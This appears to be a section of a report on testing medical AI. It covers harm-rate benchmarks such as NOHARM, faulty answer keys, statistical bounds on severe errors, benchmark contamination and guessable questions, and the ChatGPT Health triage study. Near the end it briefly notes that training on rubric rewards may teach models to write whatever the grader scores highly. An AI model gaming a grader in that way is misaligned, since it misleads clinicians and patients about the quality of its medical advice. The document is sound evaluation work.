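Even if omissions cause most severe errors, recommending more does not always make a model safer. The first version of NOHARM tested this with separate scores for completeness, which rises as an answer includes more of the appropriate actions, and restraint, which falls as it adds inappropriate ones. Across 176 models and combinations of models, completeness fell steadily as restraint rose, but safety was highest at moderate restraint. Answers miss things the patient needs when they recommend very little, and start to include harmful actions when they recommend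 too much.

Whether a model should recommend more therefore depends on how much it already recommends. When Wu and colleagues changed the prompt to make GPT-5 less restrained, its safety score improved, but the same kind of change made Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe. Similarly, in the July version, prompts that encouraged complete answers helped general models but made the clinical tools worse, probably because the tools' developers had already included such instructions.

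Ten physicians also answered a subset of the first version's cases. They scored below the best model on safety and below the average model on completeness, with no difference in restraint. The group was small, and the marking may be unfair to them because a doctor writing to a colleague leaves out what both would take for granted, which is marked as an omission. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which doctors and models may not see as part of the question.

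For the July version, 101 physicians each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they liked. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than those of many AI systems working alone, partly because the physicians left out appropriate suggestions from GPT-5.4.

Having several models review an answer in turn can also reduce errors. In the first version, the odds of reaching the top quarter for safety were 5.9 times as high for such combinations as for a single model. In the July results, however, adding models did not always help, and the gains depended on having a strong model do the final review.

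### When the experts disagree

A panel's verdict is more reliable when its members agree. In NOHARM, the three ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of appropriate and inappropriate options. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement by this measure, although they stand for mild, moderate and severe harm. Experts can therefore agree that a patient needs a scan but disagree about how harmful it would be to skip it.

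Wu and colleagues call an error severe only if all three raters judged it severe, and otherwise move it down a level. If only two of the three specialists think a missed test could cause severe harm, the omission counts as moderate. This rule lowers the severe-harm rate, while the strict marking of omissions raises it, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

People can also disagree about whether an answer contains a given action. Three physicians labelled 1,410 actions to test this, and their agreement with one another had a kappa of 0.784, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The LLM marker's agreement with them was 0.804. The marker is therefore about as reliable as another physician at this narrow task, but physicians still had to decide which actions were good.

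Judging a whole answer at once seems harder. *Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, 2026) reports that expert clinicians struggled to agree on whether AI-generated health advice was acceptable. NOHARM probably gets better agreement because each action is rated separately and because it dropped any case that a reviewer would not approve. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard*, which ranks LLMs by the urgent cases they miss and the needless alarms they raise, also excludes contentious cases. Excluding such cases makes the scoring fairer, but it removes the patients about whom a doctor is most likely to want a second opinion. A hospital building its own test could keep those cases, give credit for any answer that a substantial share of its experts would accept, and report the results for those cases separately.

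### When the answer key is wrong

Expert time is scarce, so benchmark makers increasingly use LLMs to write answer keys. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked one such key, for MedCalc-Bench, in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. The benchmark asks a model to read a description of a patient and calculate a medical score, such as the risk of bleeding. Its makers used GPT-3.5 to match patients to scores, GPT-4 to extract the facts, and scripts to do the arithmetic.

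All three steps produced errors. GPT-4 apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin in one case and extracted an impossible value. A script for a coma scale counted one component twice. One question required a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

To estimate how common such errors were, Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each of the 1,047 test answers without seeing the original. The copies agreed well enough to give a new answer in 887 cases. In 220 of these, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the copies concluded that the score could not be calculated from the description. At least 27% of the answer key was therefore probably wrong or impossible to answer.

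Three physicians then recalculated 50 answers. The original key matched theirs in 10 cases (20%), and the new one in 37 (74%). These 50 were among the cases where the two keys disagreed most, so the 20% does not apply to the original key as a whole. Only one physician recalculated each answer, and physicians make arithmetic mistakes too. Still, the new key disagreed with the physicians in 13 of the 50 cases, which is a good reason not to let LLMs correct a key unsupervised.

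The errors made good models look worse than they were. Four leading models, tested in February 2026, scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original key than against the corrected one. Part of that gap could come from models sharing mistakes with Gemini, which wrote most of the corrections, but a training experiment offers some reassurance. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-8B, one on each key, and tested both against the physicians' answers. The copy trained on the corrected key got 51.9% right, and the copy trained on the original key got 38.4%.

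An answer key can also be wrong because it follows a bad rule, not just because someone made a slip. An early version of MedSafe-Dx gave every patient with the same diagnosis the same severity, so pneumonia was rated the same in a fit 25-year-old as in a frail 85-year-old. Clinicians noticed that many answers marked as failures looked reasonable. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* reports that the old labels disagreed with a reference based on the medical literature in 37 of 142 decided cases. The developers wrote new rules that consider each patient and tested them on 250 new cases against criteria fixed in advance. The rules failed three criteria. The developers then set aside one troublesome group of cases and tested again on another 250, and the rules passed five of six criteria. Some of the AI models that helped with the comparison to the literature also appear on the leaderboard.

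A hospital can adopt the part of these audits that takes little work. When several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the answer key, a clinician should recheck the case before anyone counts the models' answer as an error.

### Setting an acceptable harm rate

Even with a perfect answer key, judging whether a 3% rate of severe error is acceptable requires comparing it with the care patients would otherwise get. The comparison in NOHARM's headline figures is doing nothing, but most clinics would provide some care. The realistic alternative to the headache tool is the triage nurse working without it.

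Suppose the clinic receives 5,000 headache messages a year, 50 of them from people with a bleed, and finds that its nurses, working without the tool, sent two of the 50 home. It could require that nurses using the tool miss no more than 4% of bleeds, or 0.4 per 1,000 messages. That baseline is uncertain, since the 95% interval for two out of 50 runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so a cautious clinic would choose a stricter limit.

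It would also need a separate limit for needless trips to hospital. A single combined score can't enforce separate limits. NOHARM's main score in the July version gives a severe error 24 times the weight of a mild one, so a developer could make up for a severe error by fixing enough mild ones. Wu and colleagues chose those weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, and did not ask patients whether one severe harm is as bad as 24 mild ones.

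### How many cases are enough

Finding no severe errors in a test does not show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. So 300 clean cases still allow a rate of 1%, and showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000. (This bound puts the whole 5% on one side. A two-sided interval, like the one for the nurses' 30 simulated calls, gives about 3.7/n.)

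Each error raises the number of cases needed:

| Severe errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

The tester has to choose the row in advance. A developer who keeps adding cases until the numbers look good will eventually pass some tools that should fail. The smallest test can also fail good tools. A tool with a true severe-error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, still has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one severe error in 300 cases.

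The clinic can check for missed bleeds with far fewer messages if it selects the cases. To show that nurses using the tool miss fewer than 0.4 bleeds per 1,000 messages, it would need 7,500 ordinary messages without a miss. Only about 75 of those would come from people with a bleed, and the rest couldn't be used to measure how often bleeds are missed. The clinic could instead test 75 past bleed cases, written the way patients write, but it would still need ordinary headache cases to count needless referrals.

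A model with no severe errors on a benchmark of 100 cases could still have a true rate of 3%, and a model with three could have a rate of 7.6%. NOHARM's 1,100 items cover only 100 patients, and a model that fails one version of a case tends to fail the others. Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between results within a case, which makes the 1,100 items equivalent to roughly 120 to 180 independent ones. With no severe errors on any item, the upper bound would therefore be around 2%, rather than the 0.3% obtained by treating all the items as independent (3/1,100). Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 separate patients and no severe errors. At NOHARM's average of 127 ratings per case, the panel would have to provide about 380,000 ratings.

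## Reading benchmark scores

Few hospitals can study 3,000 patients and collect hundreds of thousands of expert ratings, so most start with someone else's published score. These scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a fixed way of marking the answers. A score's usefulness to a clinic depends on how closely the test cases resemble the clinic's own work.

### Four kinds of benchmark

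The most familiar medical benchmarks are made of exam questions. MedQA, for example, uses multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. The model reads a short case and picks an answer, and a script counts the correct answers. Google's Med-PaLM models eventually reached 86.5% on MedQA, according to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026). In February 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) described LLMs' scores on licensing exams as nearly perfect. These exams are now saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate a good model from a better one.

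Other benchmarks score free-text replies in a conversation against a rubric, which is a list of things a good reply should or shouldn't contain. The best known is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, most of them generated by models, and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. An LLM decides which criteria each reply meets. Points for one criterion can make up for missing another, so a reply to the woman with the headache could lose points for not asking about the onset and regain them for a clear explanation of migraine. Models have not saturated HealthBench or HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations that covers the questions clinicians ask.

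In a record-based benchmark, the model carries out tasks in a copy of an electronic health record. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes one called PhysicianBench, with 100 cases from 21 specialties. The model looks up information, takes the required actions and documents its work. Software checks what has changed in the record, and a rubric covers the reasoning and the notes. There are 670 checkpoints, and a run succeeds only if it passes both kinds of check. This is much stricter than HealthBench and closer to clinical work, where a well-written note doesn't make up for failing to order a test.

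The fourth kind uses simulated patients. Software generates a patient with a known diagnosis, and an LLM writes what the patient says. The tester can produce thousands of cases and control which facts each one contains.

### One model, three scores

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both published HealthBench Professional results in September 2026. Long replies tend to satisfy more criteria, so length adjustment takes points off them.

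| Model | OpenAI's test, length-adjusted | Anthropic's test, length-adjusted | Anthropic's test, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% | – | 68.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% | 62.1% | 74.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% | – | 73.4% |

A vendor using Claude Fable 5.1 could truthfully advertise a score of 58%, 62% or 74%. The length adjustment accounts for the gap between 62% and 74%. The gap between 58% and 62% probably has more to do with the graders, since OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.4 graded the replies, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8. The order of the models also changes, with Fable 5 ahead of Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's adjusted scores but behind it in Anthropic's unadjusted ones.

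Benchmark scores are comparable only when the same grader produced them, because changing the grader can shift a score even when neither grader is plainly wrong. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports marking gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with Gemma-4-31B instead of HealthBench's original grader, GPT-4.1. The score on one part of HealthBench was 6.4 points lower than OpenAI's figure. Yet Gemma's grades agreed with physicians' judgements slightly better than the physicians agreed with one another (0.698 against 0.672, where 1 is perfect).

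Published scores can also be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that on 22 September, 19 days after publication, the company revised the model's HealthBench values because it had misconfigured the evaluations. The change log contains no mention of the figures in the launch announcement, which include the 63.4% above.

### Complete and tidy cases

Unlike an exam question, which has to contain the facts needed to answer it, a patient's message may leave some out. Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, measured the effect of missing facts.

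Auger and Scott created 1,000 consultations, spread evenly over 33 causes of headache and facial pain. For each consultation, software set the facts that the diagnosis requires, such as how long an attack lasts, and filled in the rest at random. A scripted doctor then asked questions, and an LLM wrote the answers in the style of an assigned personality, which could be rambling, terse or alarmed. A complete consultation covered 40 features of the illness, and others covered 80%, 60%, 40% or 20% of them. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini read each transcript and suggested likely diagnoses, tests, drugs and a level of urgency.

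GPT-5.2 had complete transcripts when it reached the 97.5% accuracy that Sivanathan and colleagues cited, and a list of about five diagnoses was scored as correct if it included the true one. With the same transcripts, GPT-5.2 assigned 7.0% of the patients with urgent or dangerous conditions to routine follow-up or self-care. When it was given only eight features, that rate rose to 42.9% (95% interval 28.6% to 57.1%). For GPT-5-mini, the rate rose from 9.3% to 54.8%.

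Doctors usually become more cautious when they know less about a patient, but GPT-5.2's lists of diagnoses got no longer when facts were missing, and it declined to decide about a test in only 13.8% of cases, up from 5.2%. When transcripts covered at most 40% of the features, both models advised against a lumbar puncture in every subarachnoid haemorrhage case that called for one, sometimes after listing the haemorrhage as a possibility. But that last result rests on very few patients. If the cases were spread evenly over the 33 diagnoses, about 30 would be haemorrhages, and perhaps a dozen of those had transcripts that incomplete.

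The models could not ask the patients questions, and when rating urgency they had to choose one of four levels, with no option to request more information. Pu and colleagues' results suggest that in an ordinary chat, a recent model might well have asked how the pain began. The study is therefore most relevant to tools that, like the clinic's headache tool, must give a level of urgency for every message.

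Models can also become less accurate as they receive more information. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* describes this result from ER-Reason, a 2025 benchmark built from real emergency department notes. The models may have carried early mistakes forward.

### Answer options supplied

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a patient doesn't come with a list of five diagnoses, one of which is correct. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested how much such lists affect a score. They used 175 multiple-choice questions, based on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that clinicians agreed could not be answered properly without the accompanying picture. GPT-5 got 66.3% of them right.

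The researchers then replaced the wrong options with answers from unrelated questions. When all four wrong options were irrelevant, GPT-5's score rose to 90.9%, although the pictures and the right answers had not changed. Much of the difficulty had come from plausible wrong options. A score on such a test doesn't measure how often a model would reach the right diagnosis without options to choose from.

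The answer options also give away information. Without the pictures, GPT-5 still scored 37.7%, compared with 20% for random guessing. Replacing the four wrong options with irrelevant ones, still without pictures, lowered its score to exactly 20%. The model had apparently been using the original wrong options as clues, perhaps because certain diagnoses tend to appear together in published questions.

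Shuffling the order of the options had a smaller effect. Without pictures, GPT-5 dropped from 37.7% to 32.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 37.1% to 33.1%, and OpenAI's o3 from 37.7% to 31.4%. GPT-5's drop of 5.7 points is ten questions out of 175, so chance could explain part of it, although the scores of all the models tested fell. With pictures, GPT-5 rose from 66.3% to 70.9%. In this test, reordering lowered accuracy only when the model couldn't see the picture, which qualifies Gu and colleagues' claim that leading systems "flip answers under trivial prompt changes".

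In a further test, Gu and colleagues chose 40 questions and replaced each picture with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new pictures may have been harder to read, but a fall of more than 30 points suggests that the model sometimes kept giving an answer it associated with the question. A tester can also remove the correct option and check whether the model detects that it is missing.

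### Leaked and guessable questions

Benchmark questions are often on the public internet, where developers also get text to train models. A model may therefore have been trained on a question and its answer, which researchers call contamination. Contamination is hard to prove for any one question because developers rarely publish their training data. A model can also do well on questions that were not in its training data if the wording gives away the answer.

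For questions about images, a simple check is to remove the image and see how far the score falls. Gu and colleagues found that without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the full *New England Journal of Medicine* set, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on a similar set from the journal JAMA. The JAMA questions barely tested the ability to read images, which the original scores alone would not show.

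In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) applied this check more widely. They gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro questions from six benchmarks, three of them medical, leaving out the images without telling the models. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images, and the medical benchmarks were the easiest to answer without images.

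The 70–80% figure needs some care because it does not correct for lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that scored 75% with images and guessed at random without them would keep two-thirds of its accuracy. The paper's own question counts also show that Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its accuracy on two of the medical benchmarks. GPT-5.1 provides a clearer example on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level questions with five options. It scored 65.5% with images and about 44% without them, compared with 20% for guessing. Some of the accuracy without images is legitimate, since a written history often points to the diagnosis, but the 65.5% score is then poor evidence that the model can read a scan.

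In one experiment, Asadi and colleagues used ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 questions on chest X-rays. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, a small language model that cannot process images, on the benchmark's public training set with the X-rays removed. On questions held back from the public, it outscored every leading model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations describing X-rays it had not been given.

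Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation because Qwen 2.5 came out a year before the benchmark and the test questions were private. The model must have learned patterns in how the questions were written, so scoring better than radiologists on ReXVQA is not evidence that a system can interpret an X-ray. The result also doesn't show that the model is better at radiology than the others, since it alone was trained on hundreds of thousands of similar questions.

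Benchmark makers have tried to remove guessable questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when told this than when left to assume an image was there, so that method misses some guessable questions. They removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of the questions, and GPT-5.1's score on the remaining MedXpertQA-MM questions fell to 41.1%. But if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about half of the questions, so this method also removes many sound questions.

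The same behaviour could cause harm in a clinic. When Asadi and colleagues asked models about images that did not exist, without any other instructions, the models confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. The findings Gemini 3 Pro invented tended to be serious conditions, including melanoma and heart attacks. If a photograph of a mole fails to upload, the patient may still receive a diagnosis. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% on Gu and colleagues' 175 questions without the pictures because it mostly refused to answer, which is what a clinic would want it to do.

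### Knowing when to ask and when to commit

Exam questions also don't test the ability to decide whether there is enough information to act, which is a large part of clinical work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested this in cancer care. Their benchmark has 2,005 items: 1,586 from the guidelines of the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network and 419 from published reports of patients with colorectal cancer. They ran nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026. A script marked the answers without using an LLM. Two oncologists checked a sample of the marks and agreed with 93.1% of them.

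In 348 of the guideline items, the right response is to ask for a missing fact, such as the tumour's genetic test results, before choosing a drug. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on these, at 24.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 12.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 6.9%. A model that asked for the wrong fact earned partial credit at most, so a low score doesn't mean that it chose a drug prematurely in all the other cases. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview went ahead without necessary information, or before confirming that the patient was eligible for the treatment, in about 21% of guideline items, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the other seven models.

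The more cautious models tended to make the opposite error, mentioning the correct next step in their reasoning but leaving it out of the final decision. This happened in 3.1% to 9.1% of items, depending on the model, often when the guideline allowed two or three drug combinations. The model would name the right one and then request more information instead of choosing. A multiple-choice exam would hide this problem because it forces a choice. An oncologist reading the whole answer might still find it useful, but software that passes on only the final decision would lose the correct step.

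For 42.1% of the items, none of the nine models gave the correct answer. This figure combines 35.7% of the guideline items with 66.4% of the case reports, where the correct answer was whatever the treating doctor had prescribed. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so failing to match that prescription isn't necessarily a mistake. The guideline result is more reliable, because when two other oncologists checked 80 of the unsolved items, nearly all of them from guidelines, they both rejected the official answer in only two. Zhang and colleagues think fixing the models' shared weakness probably requires a change in how systems are designed rather than more training data. A test of nine existing models can't establish that, and all nine are older than GPT-6 Astra.

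### Different users

Most benchmarks test a model alone, but in practice people decide what to tell it and what to do with its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a randomised trial that measured the difference this makes. In the trial, 1,298 members of the public read medical scenarios from a set of ten and tried to identify the underlying condition and choose a course of action, such as going to hospital. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group could use any source they liked.

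Working alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's. People may have done worse than the models alone because they left out important details or didn't recognise the right suggestion when they saw it.

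The researchers also tried replacing the human participants with simulated ones, but the simulated results did not predict the failures. This suggests that developers can't test a patient-facing product entirely with software. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may get more information from users by asking better questions. Participants were also imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might behave differently. Still, the version of the headache tool without a nurse would need a trial like this one, using the current product.

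### Uses that survive these objections

Developers have a reasonable defense of benchmarks. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* presents HealthBench and HealthBench Professional as ways to measure progress and improve the product, using qualities that physicians chose. Gu and colleagues, who are critical of benchmarks, also report that newer models did modestly better than older ones under their stricter tests.

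Benchmarks are also cheap. Running the whole oncology benchmark cost Zhang and colleagues $38.60 for GPT-5.5 and $2.07 for GLM-5, an open model. They found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 15.8% of the guideline items correctly, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 23.0% correctly. The newer model also acted when it should have stopped for more information in 158 cases, up from 56. A hospital that expected the newer model to be better would want to know this before upgrading.

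Benchmark design is improving too. Zhang and colleagues' software can generate new questions whenever the guidelines change, and Auger and Scott have kept their code private to keep it from leaking into training data. But a benchmark becomes less trustworthy when developers train towards it. Some researchers now use rubrics like HealthBench's as rewards during training, which may improve a model's medical answers but may also train it to write whatever the grader scores highly.

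Rankings are useful for identifying large differences between models. On the oncology guideline items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was clearly first, but the next five models were statistically indistinguishable. A ranking on one task may not hold on another. GLM-5 came third on the guideline items and last on the case reports, and scores on NOHARM correlate only moderately with scores on general benchmarks.

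All this supports using benchmarks to drop weak models, catch updates that make a model worse and decide what to test next, but not to predict how often a particular clinic's patients will get bad advice. Bad scores are more informative than good ones, because a model that misses haemorrhages in complete, tidy cases will probably miss them in vague messages too, while one that finds them in tidy cases may still miss them in vague messages.

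### Judging a vendor's score

Suppose a vendor tells the clinic that its headache tool "scored 95% on a leading medical benchmark". The clinic could check the claim like this:

1. Get the name of the benchmark, the exact model version and the date. If the benchmark is a licensing exam, ignore the score, because nearly all leading models do well. If the vendor tested a bare model rather than the finished product, ask for the product's results.
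2. Read ten of the test cases beside the clinic's intended-use statement. Cases that look like textbook summaries, or that come with answer options, say little about messages from patients.
3. Find out who or what marked the answers, and whether the score is adjusted for length. Compare it only with scores from the same grader and settings.
4. Ask what random guessing would score, and what the model scores with the key information removed. For a tool that reads scans, that means removing the scans. If the score barely changes, the test isn't measuring what the vendor claims.
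5. Ask how many separate patients the cases represent, and how many of the errors were missed emergencies.
6. Ask when the questions became public and whether the developer trained on them or on similar practice questions.
7. Run the product on the clinic's own unpublished cases. Include past haemorrhages with the sudden onset deleted from the message, and count how often the tool asks about it.

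## Testing for specific ways of failing

A failure-mode test is designed to provoke one specific kind of error. For example, a clinic could create a test case by deleting the mention of sudden onset from the record of a past haemorrhage. Every case in the test could trigger the error, so the clinic can learn about a rare error from a few dozen cases.

### Building a test from a hazard

Suppose the clinic adds a hazard to its table: the tool suggests a routine appointment because a family member has played down the patient's symptoms. The tester starts with a base case, such as a message from a woman whose headache peaked within seconds, then copies it and adds "My husband says it's just stress." The husband's opinion doesn't make a bleed less likely, so both messages should get "emergency department now". If only the copy gets "routine appointment", the added sentence is the likely cause,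 because nothing else changed.

Other changes should alter the answer. If the tester replaces the sudden onset with "it built up over the afternoon, like my usual ones", the tool should rate the case as less urgent. Without cases like this, a tool that sent everyone to hospital would pass the test.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) chose 28 combinations of a psychiatric problem and a risk, and had GPT-5.4 write four versions of each, from routine to emergency. The 15 chatbots rated only 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were. But when a patient needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose that level only 19.6% of the time, and 97.1% of all their errors overstated the urgency. A test made only of emergencies would have missed this tendency. Some of the errors are debatable,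 since two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63.1% of the time.

An LLM's answers vary between runs, so running each version once can't separate the effect of the husband's comment from chance. The tester should run each version several times and take the most common decision. It also helps to run all the base cases twice with identical wording and count how many decisions change.

### A small example with numbers

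Suppose the clinic has 50 past bleed cases and wants to test two changes: a relative who plays the symptoms down, and a patient who worries about the cost of care. In a factorial design, the tester uses every combination of the changes, which here means four versions of each case. With five runs of each version, the tool produces 1,000 outputs. These are the invented results, counting a case as missed if the most common decision was anything below "emergency department now":

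| | No mention of cost | Worried about cost |
|---|---|---|
| No comment from a relative | 4 of 50 missed | 5 of 50 missed |
| Relative plays it down | 12 of 50 missed | 14 of 50 missed |

The tool misses 26 of 100 cases with the relative's comment and 9 of 100 without it. The patient's worry about cost makes much less difference, with 19 misses in 100 cases when she mentions it and 16 in 100 when she doesn't. The comment adds eight misses when the patient doesn't mention cost and nine when she does, so there is little sign that either change increases the effect of the other. Every case counts towards both comparisons, so this design needs fewer cases than two separate tests.

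The tester should then compare the tool's answers within each pair. Among the 50 cases with no mention of cost, suppose the tool was right about both versions of 37 and wrong about both versions of three. In nine cases it was right only without the relative's comment, and in one it was right only with it. If the comment had no effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Comparing pairs also reveals changes that cancel out in the totals, as they would if the advice got worse for ten patients and better for ten others.

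### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers led from Mount Sinai in New York began testing it, as Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) describe in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 vignettes (written descriptions of patients used as test cases) based on 30 scenarios. Each scenario had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results.

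They presented each vignette in 16 ways, combining four changes: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether family or friends had played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance. This produced 960 responses. Three physicians set the right level of urgency. For half of the vignettes they accepted only one level, and for the other half, the "edge" cases, they accepted two adjacent levels. The results for the vignettes with one right level were:

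| Right level of urgency | Vignettes | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergency vignettes (52%), each time recommending a doctor's visit within 24–48 hours. But the four emergency vignettes describe only two patients, one with a worsening asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In those answers, ChatGPT Health often noted a warning sign but then described the patient's ability to still speak in full sentences as reassuring.

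The researchers later tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Including these would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, although OpenAI may have updated the product between the two tests. Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), reports under-triage in "more than half of cases that physicians determined required emergency care", which is true only if the textbook emergencies are excluded.

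The study shows that a relative's comment can change a borderline decision, but it doesn't show that such comments cause missed emergencies. In the edge cases, the recommendation differed from its usual level in 13.3% of responses with a comment and 3.3% without one, so shifts were four times as common with a comment. The abstract's odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between vignettes, and doesn't mean that shifts were 11.7 times as common. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and 30 of the 32 that followed a comment stayed within the acceptable range. In cases with one right answer that needed care within 48 hours, under-triage was slightly lower with the comment (13.4% against 17.9%), though chance could explain the difference.

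The study also found that a banner directing people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line appeared inconsistently. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms and in none of the 16 when the message also contained normal laboratory results. After a referee asked for more cases, the researchers added five scenarios. In one of these, the banner appeared more often with laboratory results (16 of 16) than without (7 of 16). Across all seven scenarios, 10 of the 14 vignettes never produced it. The explanation that normal results switched the banner off had come from a single pair of vignettes, and repeating that pair 16 times could not have shown that it was wrong.

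Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the banner was less reliable for patients at higher risk, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the banner was erratic. For patients with active suicidal thoughts, it appeared in 23 of 96 responses when they mentioned no method and 16 of 96 when they mentioned one, and each count comes from a single scenario.

### The dispute over the answer format

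The prompts, printed in the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, required ChatGPT Health to give a short explanation and then choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask questions. A referee objected that patients don't write like this and suggested allowing open answers. Ramaswamy replied that the fixed format made answers easy to score consistently, added the objection to the study's limitations, and confirmed that the team had not tried other wordings. Pulse, a publication for British health professionals, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed independent research but also said the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, which the company continually updates.

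Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested this objection. They gave the 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied both the wording of the message and the form of the answer. These are the under-triage rates for the four emergency vignettes:

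| Message | Answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Explanation and a letter | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might write it | One letter | 21% |

The more natural format produced the worst score, but every free-text answer counted as under-triage still recommended prompt care. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no laboratory results, the models typically recommended checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The LLMs that scored the answers put this advice in the "24–48 hours" category. A clinician who reviewed a small sample agreed with the category but considered the advice safe. In practice, the patient could have replied with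 a glucose reading, and the model could then have changed its advice.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues had argued in March 2026 that the format, rather than the models' ability, explained the failures. In their first test, which used 17 LLM-written scenarios, models scored 6.4 points higher with natural messages and free answers. On the original vignettes, models did slightly worse with rewritten messages and free answers (78.7% correct) than with the original prompts (81.8%), and the team withdrew the general claim. A clinic should test its headache tool in the format nurses will see, because it is hard to predict even whether a format will raise or lower scores.

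Neither side's evidence supports quoting 52% as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. The figure depends heavily on the asthma patient, and the clinician who reviewed the replication didn't agree that this patient had to go straight to the emergency department. The replication can't supply a better figure because it tested the models through an API, not in ChatGPT Health. It also used only the plain version of each vignette. On those versions, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies, so it is fairer to compare the 17% with 25% than with 52%.

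The result for the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results is harder to dismiss. ChatGPT Health under-triaged it in 5 of 16 responses, while all six models in the replication recommended the emergency department in every run and every format. According to the study's log, ChatGPT Health was running on a smaller model, GPT-5 mini, at the time, which might explain the difference.

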